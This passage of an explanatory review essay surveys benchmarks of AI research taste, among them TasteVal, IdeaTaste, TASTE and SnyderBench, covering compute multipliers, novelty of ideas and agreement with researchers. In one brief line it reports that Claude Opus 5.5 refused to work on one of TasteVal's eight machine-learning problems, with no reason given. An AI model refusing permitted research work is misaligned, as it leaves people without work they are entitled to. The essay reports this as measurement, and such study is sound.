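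Citations reflect whether other researchers found the work worth building on, which benchmark results don't measure. That brings citations closer to strategic taste. In Wen and colleagues' test, somebody has already chosen the goal and the two candidates, so the model judges only tactics. Whether models share researchers' preferences is a separate question, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests using proposals for AI safety research.

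Tong and colleagues also trained a second model to propose follow-ups to recent papers, rewarding it when the citation judge chose its idea. Three other language models compared its proposals with those it made before this training, and a majority of the three chose the new ones 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, and the three models had learned from much the same literature as the model they were judging, so their approval is weak evidence that the ideas would work.

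## Do models choose good experiments when no solution has been published?

In TasteVal, unlike in Tong and colleagues' study, a coding agent runs the experiments that a model proposes. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight machine-learning problems for the test. On each, the model must get the best result it can with a small computing budget, mostly by choosing well what to try next.

The problems include choosing training data for a language model, training one, adapting an existing one, predicting people's preferences and hardening a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn describe only one problem in detail, a spare they left out of the test. In it, a researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and picks 500 million to train a small language model. Every language counts equally towards the score, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only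 12 million of Zulu.

An obvious first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means going through the Zulu text between four and five times. The researcher could then test whether so much repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and whether changing the order of the documents would help more than repetition or filtering. Nobody has published the answers for this pool of text.

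### Separating ideas from programming

Bugs could hide a good idea in the speedrun test, but in TasteVal the model under test never writes the code. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it on one H100 graphics chip and reports the numbers. The coding agent may not make research decisions or suggest what to do next. Two monitoring models enforce this by checking each request and each report.

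A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking, reading and searching the web use no chip time. The model sees each attempt's score on one dataset, but its final score comes from a second dataset whose scores stay hidden, so it can't do well by fitting the quirks of the first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience in the relevant areas, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, while the expert knew only roughly what the problem would be. The experts then directed the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

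The reading refreshed the experts' memory of past results before they began. The models could search the web as they worked, so both had access to the literature.

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs. If the best expert takes 40 hours on a chip to reach a certain score and a model takes 20 hours on the same chip, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This does not mean the model would get the same result with half as many chips, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from one experiment before choosing the next.

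Two runs seldom end on the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. The weaker run counts as taking the full 40 hours, and the stronger run counts only the hours it took to first reach that score. If an expert passes a model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

The multipliers are then combined with a geometric mean, which treats gains and losses symmetrically. A model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on another gets √(4 × 0.25) = 1. An ordinary average would give it 2.1.

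The method doesn't work when a model is far better or far worse than the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in age. They then convert the results to one scale, relative to the experts. If a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model would score 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95. The figures for the newest models depend on this conversion.

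### How the models did

The table shows some of the 20 models in the main comparison. The last column gives the final score regardless of computing time, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
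| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multiplier can differ between problems by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight. When it and the experts were scored on only the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25.

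Until December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant break in the trend.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the best expert reaches a score of 0.88 in the first 17.4 hours and spends the other 22.6 hours adding the last 0.12. A model whose score is 14% higher than the expert's at every point reaches 0.88 × 1.14 ≈ 1.00 after 17.4 hours. Its final score is 1.14 and its compute multiplier is 40 / 17.4 ≈ 2.3, which are the figures for Opus 5.5. When progress slows late in a run, a slightly higher score can save a lot of time. This probably explains part of the difference between the two trends, and it means that "2.3 times the taste" does not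 imply results 2.3 times as good.

The comparison favours the experts in some ways. Their baseline is the best of two or more attempts at each problem, while a model's multiplier is an average over six attempts. An expert run also cost $9,123, including salary, against $282 for Opus 5.5. On the other hand, the experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 requests per run in the best expert runs, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description was too vague. These rejections used no chip time and became rarer as the runs went on.

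Splitting the work between two agents seems to have made little difference. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did its own programming and 0.84 when it directed the coding agent.

### Where the ideas came from

A model can score well without having an original idea, so Jaffe and Sherburn examined the submissions themselves. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, drawn evenly from each model's weak, middling and strong runs. Claude Fable 5.0 then searched the literature for precedents and put each submission in one of four classes. They also had the experts' submissions labelled. The examples in the table are invented and use the multilingual problem.

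| Class | Meaning | Illustration | Experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with new settings | Keep equal shares and try several learning rates | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way, using each much as published | Join a published spam filter to a published method of ordering documents | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | Rebuild the filter so that it is more lenient with scarce languages | 8% |
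| Invented | Contains at least one part that does not exist in the literature | Value documents by a principle nobody has described | 0% |

None of the 540 model submissions counted as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found none either. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from runs above that were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one Modified submission among its 30.

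If the 540 submissions were independent, finding no inventions would put the true rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Finding none among the expert runs is much weaker evidence because there were only about two dozen of them. Even if one expert submission in nine were inventive, a sample that small would contain none about 5% of the time. A language model also labelled the submissions, and a long enough search will find some precedent for most ideas, so a specialist might have called a few of the Modified submissions inventive.

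### What a private problem rules out

TasteVal's problems are private and have no published solutions, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, as it may have for published methods like Muon. But it can still use rules that summarise many cases. A model that has read thousands of papers on training data may have learned that removing duplicates usually helps, and roughly how many times a small network can train on the same text before it stops learning from it. It can apply both rules to a mixture of languages that nobody has studied. A model that could only compress the literature well might therefore score well on TasteVal.

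Knowing the available techniques does not tell a researcher which ones to combine. Suppose 20 known techniques might help with a problem and the researcher wants the best three. There are 1,140 possible combinations, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so choosing at random would cover about 2% of the combinations. Remembering which techniques usually work would shrink the list greatly, but researchers often can't find in the literature whether two techniques help or hinder each other on a new problem. They have to work that out by reasoning or by running experiments. This fits the weak form of the memory view.

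The experts seem to have worked in much the same way, and 92% of their submissions were Tuned or Composed. Dismissing the models' results as mere recombination of known methods therefore applies equally to the experts' results. One explanation is that experts' taste in experiments is also largely a matter of knowing many techniques and when each one works. If so, models and people share the ability that the memory view describes, and the best models now use it more efficiently on these problems.

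Another explanation is that the test left little room for anything else. Jaffe and Sherburn kept a problem only if an expert could far exceed the naive solution within 40 hours on one chip, which favours problems that known techniques can handle. A new kind of method often performs worse than a mature one until it has had months of adjustment, so an expert with only a week would be foolish to try one, whatever their taste. The experts had also just spent up to two working days reading about existing methods, which may have pushed them towards those methods. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody gave the experts more time.

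Work built from known parts can still be important. The 2012 image-recognition paper that Schulman cites might well have counted as Composed or Modified. The novelty labels describe where the parts came from, so they don't measure how much the result matters.

Models might also have improved on TasteVal because they were trained on newer papers, even if their reasoning stayed the same. Web search should reduce this effect, but a model may not search for a technique that was missing from its training data. So memory of newer papers may explain some of the rapid growth since December 2025, though it seems unlikely to explain an eightfold rise between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 on its own.

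### More thinking between experiments

More reasoning helped here too, as it had helped the better models predict results in Bansal and colleagues' test. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three reasoning settings, its multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest to 0.97 at the middle and 1.29 at the highest. The model's weights, and so its stored memory, were the same each time, which again counts against the strong form of the memory view.

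They then required Opus 5.0 to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or received the result. On the six problems in this comparison, the change made it 1.38 times as efficient as at its ordinary highest setting and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

The extra thinking often led the model to write down a numerical prediction before a result arrived and to list in advance what would make it stop an experiment early. Careful researchers have these habits, which would be pointless if choosing experiments were only a matter of remembering. But the model also searched the literature much more widely, so part of any gain could have come from having a larger record to draw on. A defender of the strong form would accept that explanation.

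### Predicting the score before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the chip time for one whose result is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately, using 1,173 experiments that models and experts had proposed on four of the problems. The model read a description of the problem and the experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and then predicted the new score.

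Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, to account for how much scores usually move. If scores had been moving by 0.02 at a time, a prediction that missed by 0.01 would have a scaled error of 0.5. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561.

No predictor could reach zero error, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even somebody who knew the true average result would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have an error of about 0.41, roughly halfway between 0.608 and that minimum. In the example, where scores typically move by 0.02, that is a miss of about 0.008.

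Predicting scores is a useful skill, and the set-up suits the memory view because the model was given a record of closely related results. Wang and colleagues found that such records helped more than extra thought. But the error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and Jaffe and Sherburn's fitted curve does not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Better score prediction is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the compute multiplier rose sharply in December 2025. Models may have become better at proposing promising experiments, or at deciding what to do after a disappointing one, without becoming much better at predicting exact scores.

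### Telling a result from noise

The experts were better than the models at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest expert runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they changed only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. They later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

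Suppose a program's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, and a researcher compares one run of the old program with one run of a change that does nothing. The change will look better half the time, so a researcher who accepts any apparent gain will keep half of such changes. Ignoring gains of less than half a point cuts that to about a quarter, and repeating the runs cuts it further. Useless changes also do damage later, because the next ten experiments may build on them.

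Fable 5.1 also packed several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway unless there was a bug. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. The best expert runs each had about 49 proposed experiments and five cancellations, compared with 24 and fewer than one for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 kept pace with the experts despite reading results less carefully. One likely reason is that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be scored quickly and with little noise, so mistaking luck for progress does little harm. It would do more harm in large training projects, where a single run can be too expensive to repeat and the gain in question may be a fraction of a percent.

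### When nobody supplies the score

In TasteVal, a researcher with little judgement can make progress by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score. Researchers at the frontier often have to invent a way to measure progress first. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems without validation data, scores or a scoring program. The instructions gave only a general description of the goal and the fact that a hidden score existed.

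On these four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score as they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't.

Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and built a test from similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. In the multilingual problem, this would mean judging progress on raw web pages full of menus and spam when the real test uses clean text. Choosing a measure that matches the goal requires a causal model of what the examiner wants, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at this.

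### Is this taste?

One could object that "taste" is too grand a word for what TasteVal measures, which is efficient optimisation. A researcher could earn a high multiplier by combining standard methods sensibly and adjusting them in a good order, without having a surprising idea. TasteVal does not test the choice of problems, which is what Olah means by taste, and 40 hours of chip time is too short to test Sutskever's kind of conviction.

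The name fits Sourbut's account rather well, because somebody with 40 hours needs a feel for the value of information to decide which experiment to run next. Nanda's tactical taste is close to this too. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves write of "experimental research taste", so the objection is strongest against people who drop the word "experimental". The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe analyses of this kind as arguments that AI's ability to "self-direct research" has doubled every three months, which is a much broader claim than the experiments support.

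Jaffe and Sherburn list several other reasons for caution. Their problems need only one chip, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. They think that the models have improved mainly at "shallow and moderate optimization" and that growth could slow if further gains require new ideas. They use the growth rate in two forecasting models but call the results naive extrapolations. However, models might do better than these results suggest, because Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of them and AI companies may not yet be training directly for this ability.

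A model may also choose good experiments without choosing good questions. Hall and Myers found, on their own political science benchmark, that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

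## Do models pick the problems and approaches that researchers value?

TasteVal gives every researcher a problem and a way to score progress. Someone deciding what to work on has neither, so most studies of that decision compare models with researchers. They test whether models propose the work that a field goes on to do, or whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced people.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of the first kind in four fields: machine-learning systems (making models run faster and more cheaply), code generation, world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They collected 30,000 to 95,000 papers per field, covering the literature up to the end of 2025, and gave AI agents a search engine for the abstracts. Each agent had 20 steps to plan, search, draft and submit one proposal.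 The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that came out in the same fields between January and August 2026.

Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from 2025. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon came out between July and September 2026. Most of these models are small or cheap, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. Some agents were given only their field. Others were also given a topic, a list of the most common tasks and methods in 2025 papers, or a topic plus access to other agents' earlier proposals.

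### How the matching works

The first score compares the sources cited by proposals and by human papers from 2026. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If each cites 20 sources and they share 5, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. Each proposal gets its overlap with the closest human paper, and each human paper gets its overlap with the closest proposal. The final score combines the two averages and is low if either is low, so a model can't do well by imitating only one part of a field.

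The second score compares ideas. A language model summarises every abstract in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the plan for testing it. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model checks, part by part, whether any of them matches the paper.

Rare agreements count for more. If a share p of the 2026 papers agrees with some other 2026 paper on a given part, that part has a weight of log₂(1/p), the same formula used to calculate the code lengths in the 20-idea example. Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% share their problem with another paper and 4% share their approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6. Matching an approach therefore counts roughly two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

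Zhong and colleagues set the human level by scoring the 2026 papers against one another. It is far below 100% because most researchers work on different things. In machine-learning systems, on average, only 13.6% of a paper's weighted parts have a counterpart in the other papers.

### What the models proposed

The models reached about 26% of the human level on sources and 18% on ideas. No combination of model, field and briefing reached half the human level on either score. The table shows how often each part of a 2026 paper's idea had a match, averaged over the four fields and, for the models, the four briefings.

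| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Both models agreed with researchers on problems far more often than on approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community cares about but fail to turn them into the approaches it chooses. This conclusion fits DeepSeek-V4-Flash better than Llama 4 Scout when their scores are compared with agreement among researchers, who also agree more often on problems because approaches are more specific. Relative to the human level, Llama did about as well on approaches (31%) as on problems (26%), while DeepSeek did worse on approaches (5%) than on problems (8%) and hardly ever matched a plan.

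One of the matched problems concerns models made of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which run for each word. On a small device, most of the experts sit in slow storage, and fetching them takes time. A 2026 paper retrains the part of the model that picks the experts so that it favours ones it used recently. Qwen3.8-27B wrote one proposal to do nearly the same thing. In another, it proposed leaving the model unchanged and using the topic of the user's request to guess which experts to fetch early. Both are sensible answers to the same problem, but only the first counts as a match on approach. Qwen3.8-27B may also have read the paper, which came out in August 2026, because the model's developers state no training cutoff.

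A count of tasks and methods better supports the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues labelled DeepSeek's proposals on automated research by task and method. When the agents had a topic and could see one another's proposals, their proposals covered about 94% of the human papers' tasks and 91% of their methods, weighted by how often people used them. They covered only half of the combinations of task and method.

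The proposals were also alike. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose its own direction in automated research, an average proposal shared 87% of its weighted parts with other proposals from the same model, compared with about 12% for human papers. Asking for more proposals helped little. Even when Zhong and colleagues increased the number by up to 17 times, to equal the number of human papers, matching levelled off well below the human level.

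The comparison somewhat favors people. An author who finished a paper in August 2026 could read everything that had appeared since January, while the agents' library stopped in December. Research groups also continue their own projects, which Zhong and colleagues say explains part of the human overlap, and an outsider has little reason to do that for them. In automated research, 3.4% of the 2026 papers repeated the approach of an earlier paper, against at most 0.5% of DeepSeek's proposals. These advantages probably explain some of the fivefold gap, but they seem very unlikely to explain all of it.

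### What reviewers thought of the proposals

A proposal that no paper matches could still be a good idea that nobody has tried. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 model-written proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. The papers scored 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. The gap was smaller for presentation, where the papers scored 63 and the proposals 58.

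The 20-point gap amounts to only about 16 percentage points of probability. Reviewers estimated the chance of success by choosing one of five ranges, such as 30–50% or 50–70%, and 20 points on the final scale is about four-fifths of a range.

The comparison also seems to have favoured the papers. Reviewers read each document's abstract, and published abstracts usually include results, as they did in Tong and colleagues' test, while a proposal has none to report. The abstract of the paper on reusing experts, for example, reports that the method generated text almost twice as fast on a small device, so a reviewer would have little reason to doubt that it could work. Hiding the source did not work very well either, because reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Some may have marked a document down because they suspected AI had written it.

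### The older models matched more human ideas

Four of the six models may have read some of the 2026 papers during training. Llama 4 Scout, with a training cutoff of August 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose web data ends in February 2025, cannot have read them. These two reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the other four reached about 14%. If the models were matching human ideas by recalling them, the other four should have scored higher.

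Zhong and colleagues also split the 2026 papers at Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's March data cutoff, which avoids comparing models of different ability. Relative to the human level in each period, the model matched the earlier papers better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

Both results are evidence against the idea that models look good on recent research because they remember it. They also make it less likely that memory lowered the match rate. The agents were told to propose something new, so a model that partly remembered a 2026 paper might have avoided its idea as already taken. In that case Gemini should have matched the earlier papers less often, and it didn't.

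The older models' lead is harder to interpret as better judgement. Most of it came from Llama 4 Scout, since Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human ideas about as often as Gemini did. Reviewers liked Llama's proposals least, giving them an overall rating of 23 out of 100 and a soundness score of 14, compared with 49 and 50 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched very few human ideas, received the highest overall rating of the six models, 47.

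If the worst proposals match most often, matching must depend partly on something other than quality, plausibly vagueness. A vague motivation such as saving memory will fit many papers, and motivation is where Llama's lead over DeepSeek was largest in absolute terms. Mao similarly found that GPT-4.1's broad astronomy questions overlapped with later papers without anticipating their findings. Newer models tend to propose particular mechanisms and numerical targets, which give a proposal more ways to differ from a paper. So the comparison between old and new models is decent evidence that recall did not inflate the scores, but it doesn't tell us much about which models have better taste.

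### Which safety proposals do researchers prefer?

In TASTE, a benchmark from August 2026, Baig and colleagues show a model two proposals for AI safety research and ask which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had not covered.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, each working alone for about six minutes, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. The discussion itself seems to have helped, because averaging the partners'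 original scores gave 57%.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they used scores from researchers who had not discussed the two proposals with the person who set the label. Those scores matched the label 77% of the time. That figure applies only to pairs on which people were likely to agree, and the researchers had discussed the proposals with another colleague, which the models could not do.

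Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, which came out between October 2025 and July 2026, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 agreed 51% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will often score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence of skill, though its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

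When two proposals answered the same question, the models dwelt on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of this kind. On the other 74 pairs, with the questions visible, Fable 5 scored 69%.

Models also seem able to recognise a quality that researchers value in a proposal without giving it much weight themselves. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But the models' own preferences hardly depended on novelty. They followed the models' views of which project was more important, and those views barely predicted the researchers' preferences.

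This matters for the memory view because a record of outcomes can't settle how to weigh novelty against importance. The researchers also disagreed with one another. An analysis of their recorded discussions attributed 23% of disagreements to different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. Different memories could explain both. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently, and 17% from misreading the proposal.

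The labels also reflect the taste of only a few people. One researcher set about 40% of them, and three set 86%. A model with sound judgement would score badly if its priorities differed from those of these three.

Baig and colleagues picked two research proposals from 40 that a model had written. In December 2025, they entered the two in the first round of choosing projects for a research fellowship, alongside proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to support much of a conclusion, and people had done part of the selecting.

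### Better designs, weaker questions

Hall and Myers built SnyderBench to compare models' research proposals with the published work of one political economist, James Snyder, who had supervised Hall's doctorate. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models first read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, and each model tried 15 times.

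AI graders and doctoral students in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited Snyder papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody yet knew the answer, which study would teach more about an important question.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models usually suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all the new models produced designs that graders preferred to Snyder's. They looked for natural experiments, where something close to chance, such as a very narrow election result, decides who is affected.

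The models still mostly failed to pick better questions than Snyder, and graders often found the models' questions much less valuable. Models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important. Hall and Myers suggest another possibility, that the quality of a question in such a field is not stable enough to learn, since the human graders did not consistently agree on it.

The contest favored the models on design and Snyder on questions. Some of Snyder's papers were decades old, and models that had read the recent literature could use better methods for separating cause from coincidence. Snyder's highly cited papers addressed questions that had turned out to matter, and the models had to compete with them at every attempt. The graders knew little of Snyder's work, but it had influenced the field they trained in.

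The split between design and question resembles the one between tactical and strategic taste, but Zhong and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with models closer to people on problems than on approaches. The two studies scored models differently. In SnyderBench, a model wins on design by proposing something more convincing than the human paper, whereas IdeaTaste counts a better approach than the human one as a failure to match.

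### Agreeing with researchers and being right

Agreement with researchers can differ greatly from good judgement. Suppose a test asks which of two ideas is better, and its answer key, written by researchers, is right 70% of the time. A model that copies the researchers' opinions perfectly will score 100% despite being right only 70% of the time, while a model that is always right will score 70%. If researchers' errors are independent, the 77% agreement in TASTE implies that each person is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 87%. If they share the same mistaken beliefs, they could agree 77% of the time and be right much less often. Inconsistency among conference reviewers also limits agreement, regardless of who is right.

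For this reason, Trehan and Chopra (2026) do not describe agreement as accuracy in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. They showed models the aim and results of 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026. The models then chose between the next step that each paper's own authors recommended and a step borrowed from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders. Eight models, mostly from late 2025, chose the recommended step both times in 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random answers.

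Ten people tried some of the same questions, seeing each pair in one order only, and chose the authors' step 61% of the time. Counted in the same way, Gemini 3 Pro chose it about 76% of the time, although the people answered only 23 of the 80 questions. Gemini's result is less impressive given that a program that always picked the step worded more like the project's description would agree with the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%, without judging which step was better.

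One disagreement shows that a model can know what researchers want and prefer something else. A paper described a team of AI agents in which the system sent a task to the right agent 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated that the system would get ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and chose to work on long tasks. The authors wanted better software for coordinating the agents. When Trehan and Chopra asked which research step the authors would choose, Opus 4.5 answered correctly. Nobody has tried both, so we don't know whether its own preference was a mistake. In most other cases, the models stuck to the borrowed step even when asked to predict the authors' choice.

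Fashion raises a similar problem for IdeaTaste. If hundreds of researchers rush into a popular topic, a model that follows them will match more papers, whether or not the topic proves useful. Zhong and colleagues accept this. Their benchmark counts weak and strong papers alike as researchers' choices, and they note that a high match rate does not imply good research.

The ratings suggest that the models' proposals were worse than the human papers, not merely different. Proposals that no human paper matched scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for matched ones, and were also rated less feasible. The gap between proposals and papers was 15 points for matched ones and 26 for unmatched ones, though about 3 of the extra 11 points came from higher ratings for the unmatched papers. If the unmatched proposals had included many overlooked opportunities, reviewers with any skill should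 have rated them higher.

This reply has some force, but both halves of it rest on the same sort of judgement. Reviewers who learned from the same literature as the authors will tend to doubt approaches that the authors never considered, and Szegedy would say that his best ideas were doubted in this way. The difference was also limited to whether the ideas would work. The overall rating was 38 for unmatched proposals and 39 for matched ones.

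Expert ratings of untested ideas held up poorly in the one experiment that went on to test the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes from the same project as Wen and colleagues' unselected ideas. It had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Before the experiments, expert reviewers rated the AI ideas 6.0 out of 10 on average for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After seeing the experiments, a new set of reviewers rated the AI ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8 again.

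The final difference between the two groups could be chance, but the much larger fall for the AI ideas is unlikely to be. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most respects, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting on paper even tended to seem less exciting afterwards. Experts preferred the model's ideas, but the results did not support that preference, so a benchmark that scored agreement with those experts would have rewarded the wrong choices.

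Current models may propose ideas that hold up better. Claude Opus 5's score on TASTE was indistinguishable from guessing, but at its highest reasoning setting it used experimental computing more efficiently than the best experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal. The two tasks differ in subject as well as scoring, and a model could be good at running experiments and bad at judging safety proposals. But its TasteVal results came from actual experiments, while its TASTE score depended on the opinions of a few people who had spent some minutes on each proposal.

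## What does this mean for claims that AI can set research directions?

The claim that AI can set research directions may mean that it can choose experiments, an approach or the problem itself. If a company's chatbot loses track of instructions in long conversations, for example, these choices would be which experiments to run, how to approach the fault, and whether to work on it at all.

- A model that chooses experiments starts with a fixed goal, such as a higher score on a test of long conversations. It decides which training run to try next and when to give up on a setting.
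- A model that chooses an approach knows only that the company wants the problem fixed. It decides whether to collect more long conversations for training, redesign the way the network stores earlier text, or have the chatbot keep notes.
- A model that chooses the problem decides that long conversations deserve the group's next six months, ahead of arithmetic mistakes or the cost of running the chatbot.

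Direction-setting means deciding which problems and approaches a group pursues, so skill at choosing experiments doesn't establish it.

Testing whether a model chooses experiments well requires running them and comparing the results with those of people on the same budget, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in TasteVal. Success on published methods also adds a fair amount of support to the claim that a model chooses well, because most good experiments apply known techniques. A model that remembers which ones worked already has much of what the job requires, though it may still try them in a wasteful order.

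Choosing an approach is harder to test because each approach needs a fair trial, which can take months. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 comes close to such a test. Agents based on its Claude models worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, reached 97%.

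The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a 40-hour week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. So this is good evidence that models can find an approach when somebody supplies a clear score, but weaker evidence that they can find one that works in other settings.

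Success on published methods is weaker evidence that AI can choose approaches. If a model was trained on the later literature, its training data includes which approach won, and papers seldom include a fair test of the losing approaches. The tests in which models picked the better of two ideas also leave out most of the work of setting a direction, because someone had already narrowed the options to two.

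A model's success on published methods is almost no evidence that it can choose good problems, because every published method addresses a problem that somebody judged worth solving and then solved. A good test would be to have a model choose problems in advance and compare them years later with the problems people chose at the same time. IdeaTaste, TASTE and SnyderBench come closer to this than TasteVal does, but they score a model by how closely its choices match researchers' or by graders' opinions, and nobody has seen what would come of working on the problems the models picked.

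### Who sets directions now

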